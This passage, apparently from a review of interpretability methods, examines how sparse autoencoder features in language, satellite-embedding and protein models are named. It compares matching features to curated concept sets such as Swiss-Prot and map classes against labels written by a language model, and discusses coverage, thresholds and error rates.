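Nearly every animal on the short list matches a feature, but the list leaves 980 features unnamed. The encyclopedia names most of the features, although 98% of its titles match no feature. InterPLM matches 143 of its 433 concepts to features. This is a concept coverage of 33%, which doesn't show how much of the SAE those concepts name.

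### The contents of the set and the threshold

A concept set can only name features for the kinds of things it lists. THINGSplus, which Yan and colleagues used to search Gemma Scope, consists almost entirely of concrete things such as animals and foods. Even if every feature in a layer responded to some object, each THINGSplus concept would have to match an average of 45 features to name the whole layer.

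Many features don't represent objects. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes features for deception, elements of code syntax and a particular position in a list, regardless of the item there. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper on describing features automatically, includes examples for the word "Further" at the start of a new point in academic writing, PHP code that hashes passwords and reassurance that a medical condition is harmless. Some of these machine-written labels may be inaccurate, but a list of objects has no correct name for features like these. Yan and colleagues' other set, which lists academic subjects, would suit some features better, such as one for the nuclear shell model, but it doesn't include the word "Further" either.

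Lowering the threshold can only add matches, so both kinds of coverage rise or stay the same. A coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold and the coverage of a control SAE at that threshold.

### A test on satellite embeddings

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, reported enough results to calculate both kinds of coverage, with controls. They worked mainly with AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google model that summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre pixel of land in an embedding of 64 numbers. They trained SAEs on 100,000 patches of land and tested them on another 100,000. Their main SAEs had 1,024 features, with about 16 of them active on an average pixel.

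A language model can read the text on which a feature fires, but interpreting a pixel requires knowing what is on the ground there. The team therefore used 14 published maps as an annotated concept set. The maps assign pixels to classes such as "cropland" and cover roads, soils and landforms as well as vegetation. Many classes overlap (several maps have their own version of "water" or "forest"), so the team sorted similar classes into 20 concept groups.

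A feature's score against a class was its AUROC on up to 2,500 pixels from the class and as many from outside it. A feature matched a class if its AUROC was at least 0.65, and it matched a group if it matched at least one class in the group. An AUROC of 0.35 or lower also counted as a match, so a feature could match a class by being less active on it. This is reasonable for measuring what information a feature carries. But the label "water" would be misleading for a feature that fired everywhere except on water, so anyone who names features this way has to record the direction of the match.

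The team counted only live features, meaning those with an AUROC above 0.51 for at least one class. The Matryoshka SAE had 672 of them. Of these, 80% matched no group, 8% matched exactly one and 12% matched several. Since 136 features matched at least one group, feature coverage was 20% of the live features, or 13% of the whole dictionary.

The team mainly wanted to know how specific the features are. The 64 dimensions of the original embedding matched a median of 12 of the 20 groups, while 88% of the live SAE features matched at most one, though most of those matched none. Of the 136 features that matched any group, roughly 80 matched more than one. Those 80 don't necessarily respond to unrelated things, because some groups occur together on the ground, as peat soils and wetlands do.

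Benson and colleagues compared these results with a frozen-decoder SAE of the same size and sparsity. The frozen SAE was just as specific, with 89% of its 974 live features matching at most one group, and it had more features with a match (234, against 136 for the trained SAE). Neither the trained SAE's specificity nor its number of matched features is therefore evidence that it learned the concepts on the maps. Training clearly improved the reconstruction, leaving about 3% of the variance in the embeddings unexplained, compared with 22% for the frozen SAE.

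Specificity was similar on Tessera, another satellite model, where 93% of the live Matryoshka features and 97% of the frozen-decoder features matched at most one group.

The results differ for concept coverage. This count includes only the 159 individual classes that occurred often enough to score. PCA (principal component analysis) re-expresses the embedding along perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along each. The untrained dictionary uses random vectors for both its encoder and decoder.

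| Representation of AlphaEarth | Classes covered at AUROC 0.60 | Classes covered at AUROC 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 151 | 147 |
| PCA | 153 | 143 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU SAE | 111 | 87 |
| Frozen-decoder SAE | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 120 | 88 |

At 0.65, the Matryoshka SAE covers 126 of the 159 classes, or 79%, though only a fifth of its live features match anything. Coverage is this high partly because the maps overlap. Nine of the 14 maps contribute classes to the "water" group, so one good water feature can cover many classes. Counting the 20 groups instead of the 159 classes would remove much of this repetition.

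The original embedding covers more classes than any of the SAEs at both thresholds, but each of its 64 numbers typically matches 12 groups, so no single class would be a good name for it. High concept coverage is useful for naming only if the matched features are also specific. The counting method can also reverse the ranking. If each feature were credited only with its best class, the embedding could cover at most 64 classes, and Benson and colleagues warn that the SAEs would then seem to have an advantage that disappears under a common rule.

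The frozen-decoder SAE has more matched features than the Matryoshka SAE but covers fewer classes, so more of its matches must fall on the same classes. It also covers fewer classes than the trained BatchTopK SAE, the closest comparison because both use the same sparsity rule. But each row comes from a single training run, and the gap of 11 classes at 0.60 shrinks to six at 0.65. The ReLU SAE covers fewer classes than even the untrained dictionary.

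### Why sparse features miss the threshold

The low feature coverage has a partly arithmetical explanation. Suppose a feature is either on or off. Let *p* be the share of a class's pixels on which it fires and *q* the share of other pixels on which it fires. The calculation for the dog feature, which added half the probability of a tie to the probability that the feature is on only for the example of the concept, then becomes

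$$\text{AUROC} = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = 0.5 + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.65 therefore requires *p* − *q* to be at least 0.3, which means the feature's firing rate must be at least 30 percentage points higher inside the class than outside. At a threshold of 0.60, the required gap is 20 points.

Real features fire with different strengths, but this changes little. It adds at most *pq*/2 to the AUROC, when every firing inside the class is stronger than every firing outside it. That increase is small because *q* is usually small in a sparse code. Even with it, *p* must be at least 0.3. A feature that matches by staying silent on a class must instead fire on at least 30% of all other pixels.

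With 16 of 1,024 features active per pixel, the average feature fires on 1.6% of pixels. Even if all of those pixels belong to the right class, the feature's score depends on the size of the class.

| Share of all pixels in the class | Largest share of the class on which the feature can fire | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.997 |
| 5% | 31% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.58 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.53 |

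These limits apply to an on/off feature with the average firing rate, which can only match a class that covers up to about 5% of the land. If forest covered 30% of the land, a feature that fired only on forest would have a precision of 1 and still score 0.53. Switching to F1 wouldn't help, since its F1 would be 0.10. To score well on either measure, a feature must fire on much of the class, and a narrow feature can't do that.

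Benson and colleagues give the same explanation for why trained and frozen SAEs look equally specific: most sparse features fire too rarely to match any group, so few can match several. The frozen SAE also has more matches, which implies that more of its features fire on at least 30% of the pixels in some class, or at least 30% of the pixels outside one.

Their results for two other satellite models, OlmoEarth and MMEarth, support this account. With 16 of 4,096 features active on average, 98% to 100% of the live features matched no group, whether the decoder was trained or frozen. With 192 active, 15% of the live features in OlmoEarth's trained SAE matched a group, and with 80 active, 7% of those in MMEarth's did. The SAEs with more active features may also have learned different things, but the maps and the threshold stayed the same.

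Some features of the AlphaEarth SAE illustrate narrow matches. The team picked three that fire mainly on woody vegetation and examined the 2,000 patches on which each was most active. For one feature, 80% of the patches had a tropical rainforest climate. For another, 91% had subarctic or continental climates. The third fired mostly in dry savanna and shrubland. When the team scored it on whole patches against one of the maps, its best class was shrubland at 0.641, just below the threshold. The team also found that the most active features largely encode location, so a type of vegetation found on several continents may be split among several regional features.

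The 80% of features without a match may therefore include some that correspond closely to part of a class on the maps. Others may respond to something the maps don't show, or to nothing a person would name. Either the score or the concept set can cause low coverage, and adding concepts helps only when the set is the problem. Reporting precision alongside AUROC would help tell these cases apart, because a feature that fires on only one part of a class has high precision for that class even when its AUROC is low. Precision across all the land would also catch the opposite error, where a feature has a good AUROC for a rare class although most of its firings fall outside that class.

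### Frequency and dictionary size

Concept coverage also depends on whether the SAE has learned a feature for each concept in the first place. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported an early test of this in 2024, using SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features trained on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers began with listed items and looked for a feature for each one:

1. Give the model a short text that ends with the item, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
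2. Take the five features that fire most strongly on the last token.
3. Have Claude 3 Sonnet write a description of each feature from examples on which it fires.
4. Ask a person whether any description specifically names the item, or part of it, as the main thing the feature responds to.

A description such as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count, but one that said "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

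The researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even in the largest SAE. Claude could list all the boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them, so the model held far more information about the boroughs than the features represented. The true share could be somewhat higher, since the test would miss a borough's feature if it ranked sixth or had a poor description.

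The researchers then tested chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Concepts that were common in the training text usually had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. The larger SAEs had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have a feature was similar across the four categories.

An SAE became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by its number of alive features, meaning features that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The smallest SAE had about 1 million alive features, so its cutoff was roughly one mention per million tokens. In the largest, 65% of the features were dead. About 12 million were alive, so its cutoff was roughly one mention per 12 million tokens. Making the dictionary 32 times larger therefore added concepts only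 about 12 times rarer. If the pattern continues, including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with about a billion alive features.

The SAE's training loss plausibly explains this. A feature for a common concept improves the reconstruction of more tokens than a feature for a rare one, so an SAE with a limited number of features lowers its loss most by using them on the most common concepts. The researchers suggest a possible link with Zipf's law, an empirical rule that the *n*th most common item in a collection is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If concepts follow it, an SAE with ten times as many features would represent concepts about ten times rarer.

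The frequencies in this test are approximate. The researchers counted how often each name appeared between spaces in a sample similar to the training text, so "lead" the verb also counted as the element. The text used for the SAEs closely resembled the text used for Claude, so the test can't show which of the two a concept needs to be common in.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the SAE's code. The researchers give the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent by activating two features together, one for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York state. Neither feature alone would match "New York City" well, so concept coverage would count the city as missing.

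Enlarging a dictionary also changes the features for concepts it already covers. A San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If a concept set contains only "San Francisco", all eleven might get the same name, or all might be rejected for covering too little of the concept. Leask and colleagues tested single features from GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes on eight labelled datasets and found that the effect of dictionary size on accuracy depended on the dataset.

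Frequency also matters for image models. When Klotz and colleagues searched for "purple underparts", a rare attribute in their bird photographs, none of the four images retrieved for the match showed it. They conclude that matching depends on both how common a concept is in the data and how good the annotations are.

A newer test shows that frequency and dictionary size can't explain every missing feature. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data with 3,200 known directions and gave the dictionary 3,200 features, enough for all of them. The most common directions were active in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. If the cutoff from Claude applied here, it would be about one in 3,200, and roughly 54% of the directions would be common enough to have a feature. The TopK SAE recovered 43%, which is fairly close to that, but the other three types recovered only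 7–9%.

The team also made a version in which all 3,200 directions were equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the BatchTopK SAE, with the same number of features and average sparsity, recovered three.

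## What happens to a feature whose concept is not in the set?

The feature gets either the name of a related concept or no name. Suppose the concept set contains "dog" and "cat" but not "pet". Of 1,000 passages, 100 are about dogs and another 100 are about cats, with no overlap and no other pets. A feature fires on 90 dog passages, 85 cat passages and 5 others.

| Concept | In the set? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
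|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | 90/180 = 0.50 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Cat | Yes | 85/180 = 0.47 | 85/100 = 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Pet | No | 175/180 = 0.97 | 175/200 = 0.88 | 0.92 |

Suppose a feature's concept is not in the set, and half of the feature's firings have nothing to do with dogs. If "dog" still has the best score in the set and passes a threshold of 0.5, it becomes the feature's label. Held-out passages and control SAEs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the match with "dog" isn't due to chance.

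A feature for a missing concept gets a wrong name or no name depending on how much of that concept the nearest listed concept covers. A feature that fires on exactly the missing concept has perfect recall for any listed concept inside it, so it passes an F1 threshold of 0.5 if the listed concept makes up more than a third of the missing one. If the passages covered dogs, cats, rabbits and hamsters equally, a perfect pet feature would score only 0.4 for each animal and stay unnamed, but if most of the passages were about dogs, it would be named "dog".

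The simplest way to catch a wrong name is to read the false positives. Here, 85 of the 90 are about cats, and scoring the feature against "dog or cat" gives 0.92. But that score doesn't show that "pet" is the right name. A feature for furry animals would score the same on these passages, and so would a feature with separate meanings for dogs and cats. New passages about goldfish and wolves could distinguish these possibilities. A pet feature should fire on the goldfish, a furry-animal feature on the wolves, and a feature for just dogs and cats on neither.

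### Beta barrels and the ends of proteins

Simon and Zou found a real example in InterPLM, where three features with similar decoder vectors all had the label "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel". A beta barrel is a sheet of protein strands rolled into a tube. TonB-dependent receptors are a family of proteins that contain one, and bacteria use these receptors to take in nutrients such as iron.

Only one of the three features, f/1503, is specific to these receptors, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two score 0.793 and 0.611 because they also fire on other beta barrels. If their recall were perfect, about 34% of the first one's firings and 56% of the second's would be outside these receptors. "Beta barrel" would be a better name for both. They presumably got the narrower name because the concept set had no general entry that scored higher.

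A feature can also match many concepts that are each too narrow to describe it. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) trained an SAE with 40,960 features on a larger ESM-2 model. They compared the features with 270 motifs from ELM, a curated database of short functional stretches of protein, and counted an AUROC above 0.9 as a match. Feature f27416 matched 17 motifs, all located at the C-terminus, one end of the protein chain. Its median AUROC was 0.97 over the 25 motifs that occur only at the C-terminus, and it had no predictive power for the other motifs.

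None of the 17 names fits this feature. "C-terminus" isn't quite right either, since the feature fired in 96% of proteins with a known C-terminal motif but in only 39% of randomly chosen proteins. "Functional C-terminus" may be closer. Keeping only the best match would have hidden this pattern, so it helps to list every concept that passes the threshold.

### Why a feature has no name

An unnamed feature may still have a clear meaning. Its name could be missing for at least four reasons, each with its own test.

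| Possible reason | Test |
|---|---|
| The annotations are incomplete | Look up the false positives in a separate source |
| The concepts are too coarse | Check whether precision is high and recall low, and whether the feature always fires on the same part of the concept |
| The set lacks the concept | Write down what the firings seem to share, mark new examples for it, and score the feature on those |
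| The feature has no single meaning | Repeat the previous test with features from an untrained SAE, and see whether this feature does any better |

The first two tests are the cheapest, since they use scores and examples that the search has already produced.

A coarse concept can leave a feature unnamed or give several features the same name. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) describes four features of ESM-2-8M that share the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". In one protein with this domain, f/6775 fires on the beginning and end of a helix-rich region, and f/5508 fires on its middle. Feature f/8254 fires in another helix-rich region, and f/9608 fires on the stretches that connect the two regions. The label is correct for all four features, but a set with entries for parts of the domain could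 distinguish them.

Some concepts are missing from the set altogether. Simon and Zou's feature f/8386 responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a structural pattern that has no annotation in Swiss-Prot, the database that supplied their concepts. The pattern occurs in proteins with quite different functions, so function labels would not identify it either. Simon and Zou also found a cluster of features that fire on glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, but have no Swiss-Prot label.

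Testing a proposed concept requires new examples, because a description written to fit a feature's 20 strongest firings will score well on those 20. A fairer test is to have someone who can't see the feature's activations mark whether the concept applies to new examples, including some on which the feature fires weakly or not at all.

It is harder to show that a feature has no single meaning, because the next concept someone tries might fit. People can find a pattern in almost any handful of examples, so the comparison with an untrained SAE helps. If descriptions of the feature predict new firings no better than descriptions of random features do, there is little reason to name it. If the firings fall into a few unrelated groups, listing the groups is more accurate than using a single label.

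### Missing annotations

Matching normally treats unlabeled examples as lacking the concept. Suppose 100 proteins contain a motif, but curators have marked it in only 30. A feature fires on 90 of the 100, including 27 of the marked ones, and on no other proteins. Its true F1 is 0.95. Measured against the database labels, its recall is still 0.90 but its precision is only 0.30, so its F1 is 0.45 and the feature goes unnamed.

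*RumiFold* describes its label scores as lower bounds for this reason. That is true of precision, but measured recall can be too high. Suppose curators have marked only the 60 most typical cases out of 100, and a feature fires on only those 60. Its recall and F1 against the database are both 1, although its true recall is 0.6 and its true F1 is 0.75.

False positives can point to gaps in a database. Simon and Zou's feature f/939 fires on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Swiss-Prot label for this motif. In the exception, the region around the activation closely resembled the labelled motifs. Simon and Zou checked InterPro, which combines several protein databases, and found a Nudix motif listed for that protein.

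Feature f/436 led to a similar result. It fires on a stretch of about 80 amino acids in peptidase S1 domains, which are found in enzymes that cut other proteins. It also fired on a protein that has no peptidase S1 label in Swiss-Prot, though InterPro lists the domain for that protein.

InterPro shows only that the motif or domain occurs somewhere in each protein, not that it lies where the feature fires. InterPro also assigns most of its labels by computer from the protein's sequence. The agreement makes both missing labels likely to be correct, but it doesn't confirm them experimentally.

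A third suggestion has less support. Feature f/9046 fires on certain glycosyltransferases. Most of these proteins have no labelled binding sites, but one does, and its sites are next to the positions where the feature fires. From this, Simon and Zou proposed binding sites for a sugar-carrying molecule and for magnesium in the unlabelled proteins, which they say need validation.

The reviewers on PREreview asked whether simpler tools would have found the missing Nudix label. A researcher could use BLAST to find proteins with similar sequences and compare their labels, or check the automatic annotations in TrEMBL, the uncurated part of UniProt. If either method already suggests the label, the feature has exposed a gap in Swiss-Prot but hasn't provided new biological information. The false positive still matters for naming, because correcting the annotation raises the feature's score.

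### Extending the set

Once the tests point to a missing concept, researchers can add it by combining existing entries, as with "dog or cat", splitting an entry into parts, importing labels from another database, or computing annotations directly from the data.

A larger set allows more matches by chance, so the held-out test and the control SAE need to be rerun after each extension. The existing labels also need to be rechecked, because a feature named "dog" may now fit "pet" better.

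Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, extended the InterPLM approach to more than 20 annotation sources. Some of these use hierarchical codes, so a feature can match at a broad or narrow level. They also compared the shapes of the protein regions where a feature fires. If those regions have similar shapes, the feature may have a consistent meaning even when no database has a name for it. A language model wrote descriptions as a third source of information.

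With this pipeline, the researchers identified at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure. In these cases, a protein had a recognisable structural pattern but no corresponding label. Of the 10,240 features, 615 (6%) also fired on consistently similar structures in unannotated proteins from metagenomic data, which is genetic material sequenced directly from environments such as soil or seawater. The researchers used this to match at least 8,077 such proteins to better-known ones.

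The abstract mentions no laboratory test or independent review of the 491 annotations, so they are best treated as candidates. A similar shape is good evidence for a CATH label, since CATH classifies domains by shape, but it is weaker evidence that two proteins share a function. The 615 features are worth naming because they are consistent, but choosing the names requires other evidence.

Setlur and colleagues computed many of their annotations. For each amino acid in a protein, they described the surrounding stretch of 21 amino acids with 44 numbers. Most of these measure the stretch's geometry, such as how much the chain bends and twists, and a few describe its amino acid composition. They trained a classifier for each feature to predict from these numbers where the feature fires. They also tested InterPro labels, sequence motifs and position in the chain.

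To check for chance, they shuffled each feature's firings within each protein 100 times and compared the real score with the shuffled ones, correcting for the number of features tested. These are the shares of features in layer 4 that had a statistically significant association with each type of annotation:

| Type of annotation | Features with a significant association |
|---|---|
| InterPro label for the whole protein | 57% |
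| InterPro label for each amino acid | 61% |
| Sequence motif | 78% |
| Position in the chain | 79% |
| Local geometry | 93% |
| Any of these | 94% |

An association only has to be stronger than chance to be significant, and with enough data even a very weak one qualifies. The 94% figure therefore doesn't mean that the set names 94% of the features. For example, position in the chain has a significant association with 79% of the features, but "near the start of the protein" is unlikely to be a good name for most of them.

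The strength of the predictions better shows what the geometry adds. Setlur and colleagues measured this strength by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score around 0.01, because a feature typically fires on about 1% of a protein's amino acids. On held-out proteins, 82% of the features with a significant geometric association in layer 4 scored below 0.3, and only 6% scored above 0.6. In layers 2 and 6, fewer than 2% scored above 0.6.

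For those few features, geometry can provide a real description. It can also separate features that share a database label, such as the four in the histidine kinase domain. Setlur and colleagues examined 578 groups of layer 4 features with a shared InterPro label and report that geometry could distinguish 78% of them. Silberg and colleagues had earlier refined the labels of individual features through a literature search assisted by a language model, and found narrower descriptions for six of eight.

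Someone still has to translate the classifier's pattern across the 44 measurements into a name such as "twisted beta sheet". The team also acknowledges a risk of circularity, because the shapes come mainly from AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, and a feature could match an error that AlphaFold and ESM-2 both make. They ran a small check with structures determined by experiment. They also switched off 200 features, and for many of them this shifted ESM-2's predictions of which amino acids touch each other more than switching off comparable features did. This suggests that ESM-2 uses some of the geometric features, though the team calls the experiment preliminary.

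### Testing a possible new concept

A feature that matches nothing in any database might represent something that scientists haven't described. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat features that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features that correlate with heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some of these features fire on amino acids already known to stabilise nanobodies, and others fire on previously uncharacterised candidates. Experts interpreted the features by hand, and a correlation alone doesn't show that the new candidates stabilise nanobodies.

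The lack of a label is weak evidence that something is new. Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* describes a search for new protein families among about 600 unlabelled proteins from viruses that infect bacteria. The study used a protein language model's embeddings instead of SAE features, but the problem is the same. An automated research platform from the AI company Goodfire ran the experiments and drafted the report, directed by human researchers.

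About 90 of the 600 proteins looked new because their embeddings were far from those of any protein with a known function. But 94% of the 600 had a near-identical match in a wider database, and most had no label because the matching protein had none either. Thirty-two had no similar sequence anywhere, and only seven of those were among the 90 that looked new. Predicting the structures of the 32 revealed no new folds. Similar searches of sequences and structures would be a sensible first step for any feature that appears to represent a new concept.

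Hou and colleagues went further and labeled features using laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the folding stability of 412 protein domains, a property that doesn't correspond to any ELM motif. They gave each SAE feature an on/off switch and rebuilt the protein model's activations using only the features that were on. The model then predicted how likely each mutation was, and training adjusted only the switches so that the ranking of mutations agreed better with the measured stability.

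The procedure selected 1,404 features. The median rank correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.61 on test domains with less than 30% sequence identity to the training domains. Across the whole dataset, the correlation was 0.43 for the original model and 0.44 for the SAE with all features on. The selected features also fired more on amino acids buried inside the protein, which makes sense because the core is important for holding it together.

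This is good evidence that the 1,404 features together carry information about stability, because the measurements came from outside the model and the result held for unfamiliar domains. It is weaker evidence about any single feature, since the procedure chose them as a group and some may contribute very little. Stability is a familiar property, so the experiment added an existing concept to the set rather than discovering a new one.

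The same SAE has 6,421 features that fire on short, continuous stretches of protein. Hou and colleagues suggest that some with a clear sequence pattern may represent unknown motifs, but leave that question to future studies. They also used the stability features to design proteins that should be more stable, but evaluated the designs only with a computer model.

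## When are curated labels better than machine-written ones?

Curated labels are better when people need to check a label or compare several SAEs, if a suitable annotated concept set exists. Machine-written labels need no annotated examples and are better for exploring features that no concept set covers.

### How a language model writes a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller language model (recounted in Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a neuron and described what they had in common. In one widely used version, the language model gets the five texts that most strongly activate the unit, with a number after each token for how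 strongly the unit fires there (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *Semantic Regexes*).

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) scaled up the approach in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In their prompts, they put markers around the tokens where a feature fires instead of listing numbers.

The choice of examples affects the label. Meissen and colleagues used a model that reads images to label the features of image SAEs. One feature for hypochromasia, which is unusually pale staining of tissue, sometimes fired most strongly on empty slides. Empty slides are pale, but someone who saw only the strongest examples might label the feature "empty slide". On tissue and satellite images, the most extreme examples led to clearly worse labels than a random selection from the upper part of the activation range.

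### How researchers score a label

The usual test is whether the description predicts when the feature fires on new examples. Bills and colleagues gave a language model the description and a text, had it guess the activation on every token, and measured the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8. Many neurons have several meanings, though, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4 described the neuron badly.

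Paulo and colleagues replaced the guessed numbers with yes-or-no questions. In their detection test, a language model reads texts that do and don't activate the feature and decides which ones fit the description. In their fuzzing test, it decides whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature.

A generation test works in the opposite direction. A language model writes new texts from the description, and researchers check whether the feature fires on them. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) include such a test in *FADE*, a set of four measures for labels. They call the score clarity, and it is a rescaled AUROC:

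$$\text{clarity} = |2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1|$$

Here the AUROC compares the feature's activations on the generated texts with those on random texts, so a useless description scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

A description can do well on detection and badly on generation. Puri and colleagues found a feature labeled "belt" that fires on the idiom "under one's belt". Suppose a detection test uses ten texts with the idiom and ten random texts that don't mention belts. The label "belt" would be enough to sort all twenty correctly. But suppose a language model then writes ten texts about belts, and two use the idiom while the rest are about trousers and car seats. If the feature fires only on those two, its AUROC is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the clarity is 0.2.

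Detection scoring can miss that a label is too broad, because random texts rarely include near misses that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Generation scoring can miss that a label is too narrow, because texts written to fit it still activate the feature. An annotated concept set can expose both errors through precision and recall if it includes the relevant near misses.

### How often the labels are wrong

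The error rate depends on the SAE, the language model and the standard for a good label. Puri and colleagues scored Neuronpedia's labels for 1,000 features from each of two Gemma Scope SAEs. Average clarity was 0.43 (an AUROC of about 0.72) for the SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.29 (about 0.65) for the one with about 65,000. They suggest that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes them harder to put into words.

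Part of the problem was the labelling procedure. When the same team used their own prompts and data preparation, their labels scored 0.57 and 0.46. Using a more capable model also helped, and showing it more examples helped slightly.

*SAEExplainer* gives two examples of inaccurate Neuronpedia labels. One label described web development instructions, but the feature was specific to the programming language Dart. Another described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written from these labels failed to activate the features. The paper presents these examples to show the advantage of its own labelling method, so they don't show how common such errors are.

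In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions by three language models for all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-9B. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours judging features, and a classifier extended each person's judgments to the rest. By this estimate, the descriptions were good for 45% to 51% of the features.

Most of the other features, 43% to 46% of the total, fired on examples with no pattern that the researchers could identify. The descriptions missed a recognisable pattern in only 5% to 9% of the features. These percentages are rough, because each researcher settled the final category of only 85 to 106 features by hand, and the categories the classifier gave the rest agreed poorly with a later, slower review. Still, all three researchers found the same main problem. Better writing wouldn't solve it, because a feature with no single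 pattern has no accurate short description.

A language model usually writes a description even for a feature with no pattern, and the description's score may not reveal the problem. When Kim and colleagues replaced the human judgments with score thresholds, 58% of the features that their review had marked as having no pattern passed as well explained. Their cutoff was lenient (an average score of 0.35, on tests where guessing gives about 0.5), so a stricter one might have caught more.

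Errors in machine-written labels can spread when researchers use those labels as the correct answers for another system. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines cases where a new labelling model seemed to fail, and attributes 43.5% of them to poor reference labels and only 27% to real mistakes by the model. The model in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) is trained on filtered Neuronpedia labels and writes a label directly from a feature's decoder vector. Its main score measures agreement with such labels, so it could get credit for reproducing a mistake.

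### Labels that miss the effect on output

A description based on the texts that activate a feature may miss the feature's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when amplified. Together, the activating texts and the output suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

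To test labels for this, the team amplified a feature while the model continued some short prompts, then did the same with each of two random features. A language model then picked which of the three sets of texts fitted the label. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the main pathway that carries activations between layers, labels based on activating texts led to the right choice 49.2% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

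The team also tried two kinds of label based on output:

- One kind comes from the tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes most when multiplied by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. These labels led to the right choice 56.5% of the time.
- The other comes from the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is amplified. These reached 54.9%.

Both kinds were worse at describing what activates a feature. Combining the two sources of information gave the best results overall. The output methods can also describe a feature even when nobody has found text that activates it.

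Curated labels have the same limitation, so the business feature might match "finance" with no sign of its connection to war.

### How the two kinds compare

| | Curated labels from an annotated set | Machine-written labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | People annotate examples once, and each new SAE needs only computation | No annotation, but each new SAE needs another round of writing and scoring |
| Reproducibility | The same data, SAE and thresholds give the same label | The wording often changes with the examples, the prompt or the language model |
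| Comparison across SAEs | Direct, if the matching procedure is the same | Someone has to decide which descriptions mean the same thing |
| Precision of wording | Limited by the list, but with a measured precision and recall | Can be very specific, but is often too broad or includes irrelevant details |
| Unforeseen concepts | Cannot name them | Can describe them |
| Features with no clear pattern | Usually stay unnamed if there is a minimum score | Usually get a description anyway |
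| Typical error | The name of a related concept | A plausible description that is too broad or simply wrong |

Matching features to curated concepts costs very little if a field already has a database like Swiss-Prot, but annotating thousands of new examples could cost far more than paying for a language model. Machine labelling also costs money. Kim and colleagues computed nine scores per feature, or about 147,000 for a single SAE. Feldhus and Kopf note that the cost of proprietary models makes this kind of research harder to reproduce, especially at universities.

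The best argument for a fixed set is that other people can check the result. If a feature has the label "zinc finger" with an F1 of 0.9 on Swiss-Prot, anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation and inspect the errors. They can run the same test on another SAE, on neurons or on a control. For example, InterPLM's shuffled model matched no Swiss-Prot concepts. Heap and colleagues, by contrast, found that machine-written labels for random language models often scored about as well as those for trained ones.

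A fixed concept set can also reveal a gap that is easy to miss in a good description. A researcher in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each description seemed accurate on its own, and the researcher noticed the gap only after comparing the two features. If a concept set included "words beginning with sta", missing "state" would lower the first feature's recall.

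The best argument for free-text labels is that nobody can list every concept in advance. One feature in the work of Kim and colleagues responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, a concept few people would think to list. Another responds to things being missing, including phrases such as "citation omitted". One researcher rejected this description at first and accepted it only after a closer look. With an ordinary list of topics, the feature would probably have had no name or a misleading one.

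### The two methods in InterPLM

Simon and Zou used both methods on the same protein features. They report that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of the features, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe a random sample of 1,200. For each feature, Claude received information about roughly 40 proteins, including how strongly the feature fired on each and at which amino acids. It then wrote a description and a one-sentence summary.

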